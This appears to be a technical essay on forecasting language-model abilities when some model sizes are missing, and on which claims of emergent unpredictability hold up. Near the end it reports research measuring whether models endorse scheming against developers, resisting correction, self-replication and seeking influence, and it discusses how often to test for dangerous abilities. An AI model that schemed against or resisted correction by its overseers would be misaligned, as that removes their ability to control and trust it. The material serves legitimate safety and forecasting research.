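The formula also assumes that a hint can replace compute in the same way at every scale. This assumption could fail if the hint supplies the step that small models cannot find. For example, a model might be good at finishing a proof when given the first half, yet never think of the opening idea on its own. The researchers have not tried hints on long tasks for AI agents or on safety tests. They suggest that a hint in these settings could replay part of a successful attempt, which would not exist for a problem that nobody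 has solved.

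## Substitutes for the missing sizes

Hints and finetuning get more information out of the models researchers already have, but they add no data points for the missing sizes. A researcher who can't afford to train those sizes can still use checkpoints of a larger model, models from other families, or models assembled from the layers of a large model and a small one. All of these differ from a normally trained model of the missing size, so estimates based on them depend on the assumption that the difference doesn't matter.

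### Checkpoints with the same loss

A large model stopped early can have the same loss as a smaller model that finished its training. Under the artificial loss formula used earlier, a 22B model trained on 780 billion tokens reaches a loss of 2.021. A 62B model would reach that loss after about 111 billion tokens, a seventh of its training. It would match the 8B model's final loss after 24 billion tokens, so its later checkpoints cover the range between the final losses of the 8B and 62B models.

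A researcher can therefore estimate the accuracy of the 22B model by interpolating its loss, which is fairly safe, and then testing a 62B checkpoint that has this loss. This method doesn't require choosing a curve for accuracy, but it does assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size.

Du and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this assumption. They trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gave 60 to 70 points per size instead of one, and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Plotted against loss, the scores from all three sizes fell on the same curve. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, models of every size scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

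The overlap is convincing but not precise. Du and colleagues judged it by eye and by the correlation between score and loss, which was −0.996 on HellaSwag. The correlation would still be high if the 32B model scored a point or two more than the 6B model at every loss. They also read losses and scores off the published graphs for Meta's LLaMA models, from 7B to 65B, and most points again followed one trend. The exception was the 65B model in the first tenth of its training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the graphs caused this. If it didn't, the exception is serious, because the method relies on large models at an early stage of training.

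Later work supports the general pattern. Lourie and colleagues found that models with equal loss had a similar range of abilities even when the architecture varied at random, as long as the training data mixture stayed the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports a single curve across model scales and several strategies for expanding the training data, but its test was easier. For GSM8K and other tasks on which small models score near chance, it uses the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and for the remaining tasks it averages accuracy over five benchmarks.

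### When equal loss hides different abilities

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller models with the same loss. Models also kept improving on those tasks after their loss had stopped falling. Du and colleagues reply that these results come from models close to the lowest loss they could reach and finetuned on each task. They studied models still far from that limit and tested them with prompts alone. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that their own results may not hold for small models trained for a very long time.

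Finetuning can even reverse which of two models performs better. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares copies of a 1B model that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small during training. Before finetuning, the copy with a weight decay of 0.1 had a lower loss (2.609) than the copy with 1.0 (2.706), but the second copy did noticeably better after finetuning on reasoning tasks. A checkpoint is therefore a safer substitute for a base model than for a model that developers will finetune.

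Two models with the same loss may also have different abilities. In the example above, the finished 22B model was trained on seven times as much text as the 62B checkpoint. It may recall more rare facts, while the 62B checkpoint may be better at following a long argument, and these differences could cancel out in the average loss. Researchers can check for this at the sizes they did train. If the 62B checkpoint that matches the 8B model's loss also matches its score on the task, they have some reason to trust the method at 22B.

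Even if the check succeeds, all the checkpoints come from a single seed. Loss also depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so Du and colleagues' loss threshold of 2.2 does not transfer to another model family.

### Unfinished learning rate schedules

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. A high rate gives fast progress but keeps the parameters jumping around good values, so the loss drops further once the rate falls. A 62B checkpoint taken at 111 billion tokens from a longer run therefore has a higher loss than a 62B model whose learning rate schedule was planned for 111 billion tokens. The longer run would need more training than the formula suggests to match the 22B model.

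Plotting scores against loss removes part of this distortion, because a high learning rate should make both worse. Du and colleagues checked this with 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens with its own complete learning rate schedule. The finished models largely fell on one curve across sizes and training lengths, and their intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend with more scatter. But all these models were near chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unfinished schedule changes the loss at which models begin to score above chance on those benchmarks.

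Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, describe the distortion with a formula. The team, at Meta, found that loss curves from different sizes have the same shape after rescaling. Leaving out a short initial period, the loss after a fraction x of the training is

L(x) = L₀ + Φ(x) × (L_final − L₀)

L₀ is a constant for the family, L_final is the model's loss at the end of training, and Φ is a curve that all sizes share and falls to 1 at the end. Suppose L₀ is 1.6 and Φ is 1.2 halfway through training. At that point, a model that will finish at 2.1 has a loss of 2.2, and a model that will finish at 2.0 has a loss of 2.08. An ordinary scaling law supplies the final loss, so the formula predicts the whole training curve of a size that nobody has trained.

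The shape of Φ depends on the learning rate schedule:

Φ(x) is proportional to A + 1 / (S(x) + Q) + R × s(x)

Here s(x) is the current learning rate as a share of its peak, S(x) is the total of s up to that point, and A, Q and R are fitted constants. The term with S shrinks as training continues, while the term with s is the penalty for a learning rate that is still high. In Marin's Delphi runs, the penalty stays constant while the learning rate is level and disappears over the last fifth of training. Checkpoints from the level stretch can be compared with one another, but they all look worse than finished models.

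When fitted to models with 1.2B to 4.2B parameters, the formula predicted the loss of a 7B model to within 0.5% throughout training. Bu and colleagues also applied it to a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token. They used Microsoft's smaller models and the first three of the large model's 95 checkpoints, and the average error on the remaining checkpoints was 0.34%. Microsoft had already published the scaling law for the final losses, so this mainly tested the shape of the loss curve.

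The shared curve also makes checkpoints more useful for fitting scaling laws. If the formula holds, the losses of all model sizes at a fixed fraction of their training, such as 50%, follow a power law with the same exponent as the final losses but a different floor. Researchers can then estimate the exponent from every stage of every run.

However, the method requires every size to have the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same schedule shape, with the learning rate and weight decay adjusted to the length of the run. GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM used about the same number of tokens for most or all of their sizes, so their tokens per parameter vary and the method cannot estimate their missing sizes. Bu and colleagues also found shared curves for some task scores, including HellaSwag accuracy. HellaSwag is an easy case, since its scores improve steadily from the start in Du and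 colleagues' experiments.

### Placing many families on shared axes

Hundreds of public models exist at sizes that any one family lacks, but the same amount of compute produces different abilities in different families. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore replace compute with a measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

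The method links compute to a task in two steps:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

log-odds of success on the task = β × capability + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α are the same for all families. Families can therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general capability, but models with the same capability scores should do equally well on the task. In practice there are three capability scores, each with its own constants.

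Ruan and colleagues express the result as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well. Suppose the combined capability score of Llama 2 models rises by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute. If another developer's model used 10²² FLOPs and scores 1 more than a Llama 2 model that used the same amount, a Llama 2 model would need 10^22.5, or about 3.2 × 10²², FLOPs to match it.

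"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, the paper fitted the curve to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic, it lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The scores followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. The formulas were published in May 2024 and later worked for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

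This is good evidence that scores on these tasks are closely tied to general capability. Unlike the forecasts in earlier sections, though, it required the model to exist already, because Ruan and colleagues predicted a strong model's score on subtraction from the same model's scores on other benchmarks. Using benchmark scores makes the method useful for models whose compute is secret. For example, it used weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents.

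For a size that nobody has trained, a researcher would first have to interpolate the capability scores within the family. Ruan and colleagues report that the main score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 in each family. An R² that high is easy to reach when a family has only three to five models. The invented S-shaped curve from the section on scoring, tested at four sizes that each differ from the next by a factor of eight, has an R² of 0.89 even though more than three-quarters of its rise is between two neighboring sizes.

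Ruan and colleagues' collection covers more of the middle of the curve than a single family of five models could. But a single curve fitted to all the families would be gradual even if each family rose suddenly, as long as the rises came at slightly different capability levels. The evidence against a jump is the individual models that score partway up, and even those do not show how wide the rise is within any one family.

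The method requires no training and little testing. Testing 12 models, chosen to represent the range of capabilities, was enough to reproduce the main trends found with all 47.

### The best scores at a given amount of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of which had some post-training (further training after the main run, such as practice at following instructions). For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should have 98% of the models at or below it. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the curves give 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

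To see whether such curves last, researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. They used only amounts of compute that both periods covered, so this was a test of interpolation. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Averaged over all six, the error was 2.2 points, only modestly better than the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

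On mathematics, the score attainable at a given model size kept rising over time. A separate fit, based on model size and release date, estimates that the attainable MATH score for a 13B model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the attainable score rose from 15% to 52%. A curve fitted to old models can therefore badly mispredict a new model's score, even if the new model's size is well inside the tested range.

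Testing thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues developed an algorithm to choose which ones to test. They assumed that testing costs rise in proportion to parameter count. At each step, the algorithm picks the model that would most reduce the curve's average uncertainty per unit of cost, with a bonus for choices that help cover the whole range of compute. It recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget, and with only 5% on two of the benchmarks. These savings apply only to testing, since other people had already paid to train the models.

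The curve gives an approximate ceiling on the score of a missing size. If a 22B model were trained with 10²³ FLOPs, the curve would show what the most successful developers achieved with that much compute. The family's own 22B model could score far lower.

### What differs between families besides scale

Training data is the most obvious difference between model families. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Microsoft's Phi models stand out for reaching high capability with little compute. Their training data includes text generated by other models, and their compute totals leave out the compute used to generate it. Step-by-step reasoning prompts also begin to help Phi and the DeepSeek-Coder programming models at smaller training budgets than other families, but the benefit then grows more slowly. It is therefore unsafe to use one family's threshold or growth rate to fill a gap in another's results.

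Distilled models cause a similar problem. A distilled model is a small "student" trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's score partly reflects the compute that went into the teacher, so the student looks unusually efficient when its score is plotted against its own compute. Including such models in a scaling curve raises the scores at the small end and makes the effect of scale look weaker than it is in ordinary training.

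Post-training affects some tasks much more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that base models came close to the best scores on MMLU-Pro but fell far below them on MATH and IFEval. Comparing a small base model with a larger post-trained one would therefore exaggerate the effect of size on math scores. Base models also often scored lower than base models from other families that were trained with less compute. The curve for the best post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute, though partly because it describes the top of a large group instead of single models.

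Test questions can also leak into the training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose questions became public in February 2025. They checked whether models released after that date did better on it than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones had a small advantage, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The comparison would miss leaks that raised scores on both tests. Ruan and colleagues do not correct for leaked questions, which they list as a limitation of their method.

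### Building intermediate sizes from two models

A model built from another model's layers avoids some of these differences. Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation*, describe a way to make many intermediate sizes with one training run:

1. Copy a large teacher model and remove about every other layer to make a student.
2. Train the student to predict text and to match the teacher's predictions. Each student layer also learns to match the output of the block of teacher layers that it replaces.
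3. Swap student layers for the original teacher blocks, one at a time. Each swap gives a slightly larger model, with no further training.

In the main experiments, the teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with 4.4B parameters by the team's count. The student had 2.7B parameters and trained on only 2.1 billion tokens. As the team restored the teacher's blocks, average accuracy on ten classification tasks rose smoothly from the student's level to the teacher's. Scores on tasks with written answers rose less smoothly. When the student started from random parameters instead of the teacher's layers, restoring blocks hardly helped. When the team removed layers from the teacher without any distillation, accuracy fell steeply below 4B parameters.

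Kangaslahti and colleagues compared these patched models with models distilled separately at each size. The two kinds did about equally well at the smaller sizes, and the patched models did better at the larger ones. This is probably because the distillation text was worse than Qwen's original training data, so retraining more of the network did more damage. When the teacher was Pythia 2.8B, which was originally trained on the same text collection as the distillation text, the separately distilled models did better at every size.

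The patched Qwen models compare less favourably with pretrained models from their own family than with those from other families. They matched Pythia 2.8B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B at similar sizes, but those models come from other families and were trained on different data. The 5.6B student made from Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than the pretrained Qwen3-4B, despite having 1.2B more parameters. The 8.5B student made from Qwen3-14B also did worse than the pretrained Qwen3-8B.

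Accuracy does not always change smoothly as layers are swapped, either. When the team kept only every fourth teacher layer, accuracy rose with the first few swaps, fell with the next ones and then rose again. It fell where the student's layers had not learned to imitate their teacher blocks well.

### The order of the swaps

A patched model's score depends on which blocks the researcher has restored as well as how many. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) tested every order of swapping layers in two small students with six layers each, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2. Six layers can be swapped in 720 orders, which pass through 64 different models. With the best order, scores followed a nearly straight line from student to teacher. With the worst, only two of the five intermediate models were better than the student.

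Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia 6.9B had too many possible orders to try them all, so the team sampled 200 for each model. The order again made a substantial difference. Swapping from the last layer to the first gave the best loss, but other orders gave better task scores, another case where a good loss did not guarantee the best task performance.

At each step, the team's own method, KLPatch, restores the block that brings the model's predictions closest to the teacher's. It beat all 200 random orders for Qwen3-4B and Pythia 6.9B, and all but one for Qwen3-8B.

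### Patched models and separately trained ones

A smooth path from student to teacher doesn't show that abilities grow smoothly with size, because each restored block makes the model not only larger but also a closer copy of the teacher. Kangaslahti and colleagues confirmed this growing similarity by comparing the models' internal outputs. The patched models gradually recover abilities that the teacher learned at full size, whereas a separately trained model would have to learn them on its own.

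In a hypothetical model family, ordinary training gives 10% accuracy at 6B parameters and 80% at 8B, with a sudden jump at 7B. A student distilled from the 8B model might score 30%, and restoring the 8B model's blocks might raise the score steadily to 80%. This steady rise would be compatible with the sudden jump under ordinary training.

Another objection is that the researcher chooses the order in which to patch layers, and this choice can determine whether the curve between the same student and teacher is nearly straight or dips. A family of models trained in the usual way involves no such choice. Picking the order that gives the smoothest curve and then citing its smoothness as evidence would be circular. Patched models also differ only in depth, because every layer must be as wide as the teacher's, whereas developers who train a larger model usually make it both wider and deeper.

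If a patched model with 3.5B parameters can do a task, a network of that size and shape has the capacity for it, but this is only weak evidence that ordinary training at 3.5B would produce the ability. Zhao and colleagues' results separated the smallest size that can learn a task from the smallest size that usually does, and the smallest size that can hold an ability copied from a larger model may be lower than both. A patched model's success therefore can't be used to lower the upper end of a threshold interval for ordinary training. Its failure is no better as evidence, since the pretrained Qwen3-4B outperformed a larger student.

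A fair test would compare patched models with an ordinary model that the developer had trained within the same size gap, using the same tasks for both. The comparisons within the Qwen family come closest to this, and the patched models did worse in them.

The table compares the substitutes with training the missing size itself.

| Method | Cost | Main assumption | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
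| Checkpoints of a larger model | Testing only, if the developer saved them | Equal loss means equal ability when the data and recipe are the same | How would a model with this loss do on the task? |
| Universal scaling law | Several small runs with matched settings | Every size has the same loss curve after rescaling | What loss would the missing size have at each stage of training? |
| Observational scaling | Testing about 10 to 20 public models | Families share the same link between general capability and the task | How would a model with these benchmark scores do on another task? |
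| Prescriptive scaling | Testing thousands of public models, or a selection with about 20% of the cost | New models use methods similar to those of the models in the sample | How high a score can developers reach with this much compute? |
| Boomerang distillation | One short distillation run, then testing | Student layers and teacher blocks are interchangeable | How well does a compressed version of this teacher work at a given size? |
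| Training the missing size | A full training run | The run is typical of its size | How does a model of this size do on the task? |

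## Which claims of unpredictability survive sparse data

Critics of emergent abilities argue that published scaling curves show jumps because the models in between are missing. They expect the curve to be smooth once enough sizes are tested, since one extra parameter can't plausibly take a model from guessing to answering accurately. Wei restates this objection without naming who made it.

In reply, Wei concedes that the curve may be smooth but argues that performance would still stay flat up to some size, and that extending the flat part would give no warning of the rise. This can be true even if the critics are right about the shape of the whole curve, because Wei's point is about how much someone can learn from its lower end.

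Both sides' claims need a qualification. Wei credits Tal Linzen, a language model researcher, with the point that the definition of emergence should name a minimum size. A model with one or two parameters can't do anything, so every ability is absent from small enough models. The critics' argument holds for the average over many training runs but not for single runs. If half the runs at a given size succeed and half fail, a kind of split that Zhao and colleagues observed, then half the time one of two models that differ by a single parameter will succeed and the other will fail. A curve with one run at each of many closely spaced sizes would then be jagged, and only the average over seeds would be smooth.

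### Four claims that need different evidence

People who call an ability unpredictable may mean any of four things, and results from a few model sizes are good evidence for only one of them.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Can a few sizes provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The curve is discontinuous | None from a finite set of sizes, which can only show that the rise is narrower than some ratio | No |
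| The curve is steep compared with the spacing of the models | A clear failure and a clear success at neighbouring sizes, with enough questions and preferably several seeds | Yes |
| Nobody could have forecast the rise from smaller models | Repeated failures by good forecasting methods, with the forecasts on record before the large model's results | Hardly ever |
| Nobody did forecast the rise | A search of the forecasts that people published beforehand | The number of sizes is irrelevant |

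The claim that performance changes discontinuously with scale is the strongest claim of unpredictability and the least useful. Parameter counts are whole numbers, so every scaling curve consists of separate points, and the practical question is how wide a range of model sizes the rise covers. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar and colleagues (2024) point out that a phase transition in physics is formally defined as a discontinuity in some property of a system or in its derivatives, but they doubt that research on language models should adopt this definition. Learning from examples in the prompt may not be a phase transition in that sense, yet it clearly gives larger models abilities of a different kind.

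Two neighbouring sizes can establish the modest claim that an ability improves steeply relative to the spacing between tested models. But whether the claim holds depends on the developer's choice of sizes as much as on the ability. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time, and the log-odds of success rise smoothly by 1 with each doubling of scale. A model twice as large would succeed 5% of the time, one eight times as large 29%, and one 39 times as large 80%. With LaMDA's spacing, this ability would seem to grow gradually, while across Gopher's widest gap, which is 39-fold, it would seem to appear suddenly. The claim still matters to a developer whose next model will be eight times as large, because the success rate will rise by 27 points whatever the curve looks like in between.

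A claim that nobody could have forecast a rise in performance has to specify the smaller models available, how far the forecast had to extrapolate, and the methods allowed. Anwar and colleagues note that the published tests of formulas for individual tasks extended only to about twice the scale used in the fit. They suggest borrowing a stricter standard from other sciences, under which a power law is useful only if it extrapolates over at least a hundredfold range. An ability could be predictable at twice the fitted scale and still count as unpredictable by this standard.

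One good forecast is enough to refute the claim that an ability is unpredictable. A failed forecast is evidence only against the method used, and with three or four model sizes, even the right method could fail for lack of data. Good forecasts have already refuted the claim for some abilities. For example, the hint-based forecast of GSM8K came within three points of the actual score, even though every small model had scored near zero. However, the researchers made this forecast after the large model existed.

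A rise in performance may have gone unforecast only because nobody tried to forecast it, as MMLU illustrates. Wei and colleagues listed MMLU as emergent in 2022. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that its unpredictability depended heavily on the format of the questions. Compute explained 28% of the variation in a model's loss on the answers when the model had to answer with only the letter of an option, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the option's full text. The best accuracy hardly changed (82.0% with the letter alone and 81.3% with the full text).

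The team then predicted accuracy from loss and checked the predictions on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models left out of the fit. So accuracy on MMLU is more predictable than it looked in 2022. But the team compared several formats before choosing one, and needed an extra 8B model to link loss to accuracy. Prediction would have been much harder with only small models and the standard format.

### Dense sizes below the rise

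More sizes can settle an argument about the shape of a curve and still be no help to a forecaster. Suppose that an ability reaches 50% accuracy at 20B parameters and that its log-odds rise by 4 with each doubling. A developer who trained five sizes across the rise would see a smooth curve:

| Size | 10B | 14B | 20B | 28B | 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

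Suppose another developer trains 20 sizes between 1B and 5B, each only 9% larger than the last, and tests every model on 100 questions. The 5B model's true accuracy is 0.03%, and the smaller models' is lower. There is a 92% chance that all 20 models get every question wrong. This family has far more sizes than any discussed so far, but its results give no hint that a 40B model would be nearly perfect.

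Missing intermediate model sizes are a good reason to doubt a discontinuity inferred from a published graph. They don't show that the ability was predictable from smaller models, because seeing a smooth rise requires testing models in the size range where the rise occurs.

### Is half the compute ever too little?

Wei also makes the much stronger claim that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Few model families could provide the measurements needed to test this claim.

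PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla have no neighbouring sizes that close. LaMDA has some, but its arithmetic scores rose above zero between 29B and 69B, a 2.4-fold gap. That leaves GPT-3. Going from its 6.7B model to its 13B model increases both parameters and compute 1.9-fold, because both models trained on the same number of tokens. Wei mentions a spike between 7B and 13B, but as proof that emergence is still visible on a linear axis.

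GPT-3's few-shot scores on two-digit addition make a test possible. A forecaster with only the results at 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B (4.5%, 8.9% and 11.9%) could have extended them to 13B in several ways:

| Method | Forecast at 13B |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve through the 2.7B and 6.7B scores | 15% |
| Logistic curve fitted to all three scores | 18% |
| Power law for accuracy through the 2.7B and 6.7B scores | 15% |
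| Straight line for the success rate per digit, converted back to whole answers | 15% |
| Actual score | 55.5% |

All four forecasts are about 40 points too low. The smaller models were already getting some sums right and slowly improving, so a flat stretch at zero can't be the cause. Partial credit doesn't help either, at least in the rough form of a success rate per digit. On this task, Wei's statement holds for the obvious methods of extrapolation.

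The evidence for Wei's statement comes from one pair of models and a few kinds of arithmetic, so it is unclear how far the statement holds beyond them. The evidence shows that doubling model size can bring a large surprise, but not how often this happens. OpenAI trained one model at each size, so the 13B run may have turned out unusually well or the 6.7B run unusually badly. Performance on two-digit subtraction also rose steeply between these sizes, but this adds little evidence because it comes from the same two models. A forecaster with access to the models could also have examined which sums the 6.7B model got wrong, or given it hints, and nobody has shown that such methods would have failed.

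### Smooth measures found afterwards

Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring suggests another answer to Wei, that an ability is predictable if some measure of it improves smoothly. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts their results but not this conclusion. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), he compares a language model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, so someone who measures the height can predict the success.

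Measuring how high someone jumps helps predict whether they will clear a hurdle because we already know that height is what matters. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step in a series to be right, just as an exact-match answer requires every token to be right. Barak argues that we may not know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts, particularly before any person or model has solved it. Even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we might then be unable to predict which tasks it could do that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

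Forecasting how often a model will complete a multi-step task requires knowing how many steps the task has and what skills they require. Suppose that errors are independent and a forecaster correctly predicts that a future model will get 90% of steps right. The model will then complete a five-step task 59% of the time and a 15-step task 21% of the time. If one of the steps requires a skill that the forecaster didn't measure, the true rate could be zero.

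Anwar and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which the scaling curve of an ability looks emergent because the ability combines several smoothly improving skills whose success rates multiply. Researchers could predict the combined ability accurately if they had a valid list of those skills, but they are unlikely to have one for many abilities of interest.

Anwar and colleagues argue that a smooth measure shows that progress is predictable only if researchers can identify the measure beforehand and it tracks the ability faithfully. A measure can be easy to predict and still have little to do with the ability. They consider it unclear whether the published measures track abilities faithfully, and they see too little evidence that a suitable measure exists for every ability that people have called emergent.

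Barak and several co-authors trained small networks on parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Both the error and the loss dropped abruptly, but the weights on the relevant bits had been growing gradually beforehand. This progress did not show up in the loss, and the researchers could measure it only because they had designed the task and knew which bits were relevant.

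Barak doesn't count cases, so his argument doesn't establish how many abilities are unpredictable, but it does show how researchers could reply convincingly. They would choose a measure using small models alone, publish a forecast of a larger model's exact score, and then train or test that model. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, with good results on the one group of problems it reported. Finding a smooth curve among dozens of metrics after seeing the large model's results is much weaker evidence, because one of them could look smooth by chance, just as a search through hundreds of tasks will turn up a few chance jumps.

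### Size thresholds in safety findings

Safety researchers have also reported behaviours that appear at a particular size. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether Anthropic's models would give less biased answers when told to avoid bias, and concluded that this ability emerges at 22B parameters. They tested eight sizes (810M, 1.6B, 3.5B, 6.4B, 13B, 22B, 52B and 175B), so the model at the reported threshold is only 1.7 times the size of the next one down, a very narrow gap by the standards of the early emergence claims.

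The result looks less tidy when its three experiments are considered separately. In Winogender, the model fills in a pronoun in sentences about people's jobs, such as a nurse whose shift is ending. The score is the correlation between the model's probability of writing a female pronoun and the real share of women in each occupation. Without any instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it only in models of 22B and above, so the threshold interval is 13B to 22B. The correlation came close to zero only at 175B, and only when the model also reasoned in writing before it answered. These results are evidence of where the effect begins, but they don't show a sudden jump.

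The second test, BBQ, measures whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the text does not give enough information to answer a question. Without instructions, the bias score stayed near zero until models reached 22B parameters, then climbed to about 0.20. Smaller models had almost no measured bias, so the test could not show whether they could correct it.

The third test measured whether a model's answers about if a law professor should admit a student differed between Black and white students with the same record. Below 52B, the difference was close to zero with or without a simple instruction to be fair. At 52B, the model was about 15% less likely to admit Black students than white students without the instruction, and about 5% more likely with it. The threshold interval is 22B to 52B, and the harm and the correction again appear together.

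The results depended on the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as well as on model size. All the models had gone through RLHF, which rewards answers people prefer. On the admissions test, the 175B model with the simple instruction favoured white students by 15% after 50 steps of RLHF and Black students by 10% after 1,000 steps. A threshold stated in parameters therefore depends on how long RLHF lasted. Ganguli and colleagues also used one RLHF run per size and did not systematically vary prompt wording.

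*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports a threshold almost six times lower. Of the seven models tested, those with 3.8B parameters or more could correct themselves. But the models came from four families: GPT-2 at 355M and 774M, OLMo at 1B, Phi-3 at 3.8B, and Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. The change from OLMo, which failed, to Phi-3, which succeeded, is therefore also a change of developer, with different data and with safety training that Liu and colleagues consider important. Phi-3 also beat the 70B Llama 2 model on BBQ, which size cannot explain.

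The two papers also scored the models differently. Liu and colleagues counted a Winogender answer as fair only if it began with "they", "their" or "them", whereas Ganguli and colleagues measured a correlation across occupations. Phi-3's success shows that language models in general don't need 22B parameters, but not that they need at least 3.8B. It also does not change the interval for Anthropic's own family.

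More recently, Held and colleagues trained many more models, 255 in total, at seven compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, each 1.7 to 3 times the one before. They measured the probability that each model assigned to risky answers in 154 sets of questions written by an Anthropic model. Answers that favoured self-improvement, influence over people or self-replication became more likely with compute. Answers that involved scheming (secretly working against the developers) or incorrigibility (resisting correction) mostly did not. The probability of scheming answers changed by at most 0.06 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute for each of the three training data sets.

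Held and colleagues conclude that such adversarial risks do not appear to emerge under pretraining. The closely spaced budgets support this well within the tested range but very little beyond it. The largest budget is about 3,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, and the average probabilities all lay between about 49% and 53%, close to what a model with no preference between two answers would give. A flat trend near that level could still rise at larger budgets, however many models were tested. Another limitation is that the questions measure which statements a model endorses, and a model could endorse a statement about scheming without being able to scheme, or be able to scheme without endorsing one.

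### How far apart to test for dangerous abilities

If a dangerous ability could rise steeply between two models, developers need to decide how often to test for it. Anthropic used to require a full assessment once a model was four times ahead of the last fully assessed one in "Effective Compute", or once six months of finetuning and other improvements had accumulated (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Effective Compute accounts for better methods as well as more training compute. A fourfold increase means that the model has improved on relevant tasks as much as it would have if the developer had quadrupled the older model's training compute.

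Whether a fourfold gap between tests is safe depends on the slope of the curve. Suppose the last model tested completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, which is a log-odds of −3.89. A fourfold increase is two doublings. If the log-odds grow by 0.5 per doubling, they reach −2.89, or a 5% success rate. If they grow by 2 per doubling, they reach 0.11, or 53%. The last column shows the widest gap between tests that keeps the success rate from passing 10% before the next test.

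| Growth in log-odds per doubling | Success after a fourfold increase | Largest increase that keeps success at or below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 10.5-fold |
| 1 | 13% | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 53% | 1.8-fold |
| 4 | 98% | 1.3-fold |

Real tasks cover much of this range. GPT-3's log-odds on HellaSwag grew by about 0.13 per doubling in model size between 6.7B and 175B parameters, while on two-digit addition they grew by 2.3 per doubling between 6.7B and 13B. Between 2.7B and 6.7B, growth on addition had been only 0.25 per doubling, so a developer who used that slope to space the tests would have expected a fourfold increase in model size to be harmless.

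The starting rate is also uncertain. If the older model failed all 50 questions on a test, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%. A fourfold increase in scale would then raise that rate to 14% with the gentler of the example's two slopes and to 77% with the steeper one.

Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute during pretraining on a weighted mixture of data sets, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. An average over many tasks can rise smoothly while one of them jumps, so limiting the average's growth does not limit the growth of a particular dangerous ability. The policy did ask for informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next full assessment, and it let the company choose a shorter interval between assessments for a model just below a danger threshold.

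The first version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin between the tested model and one that would be dangerous. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

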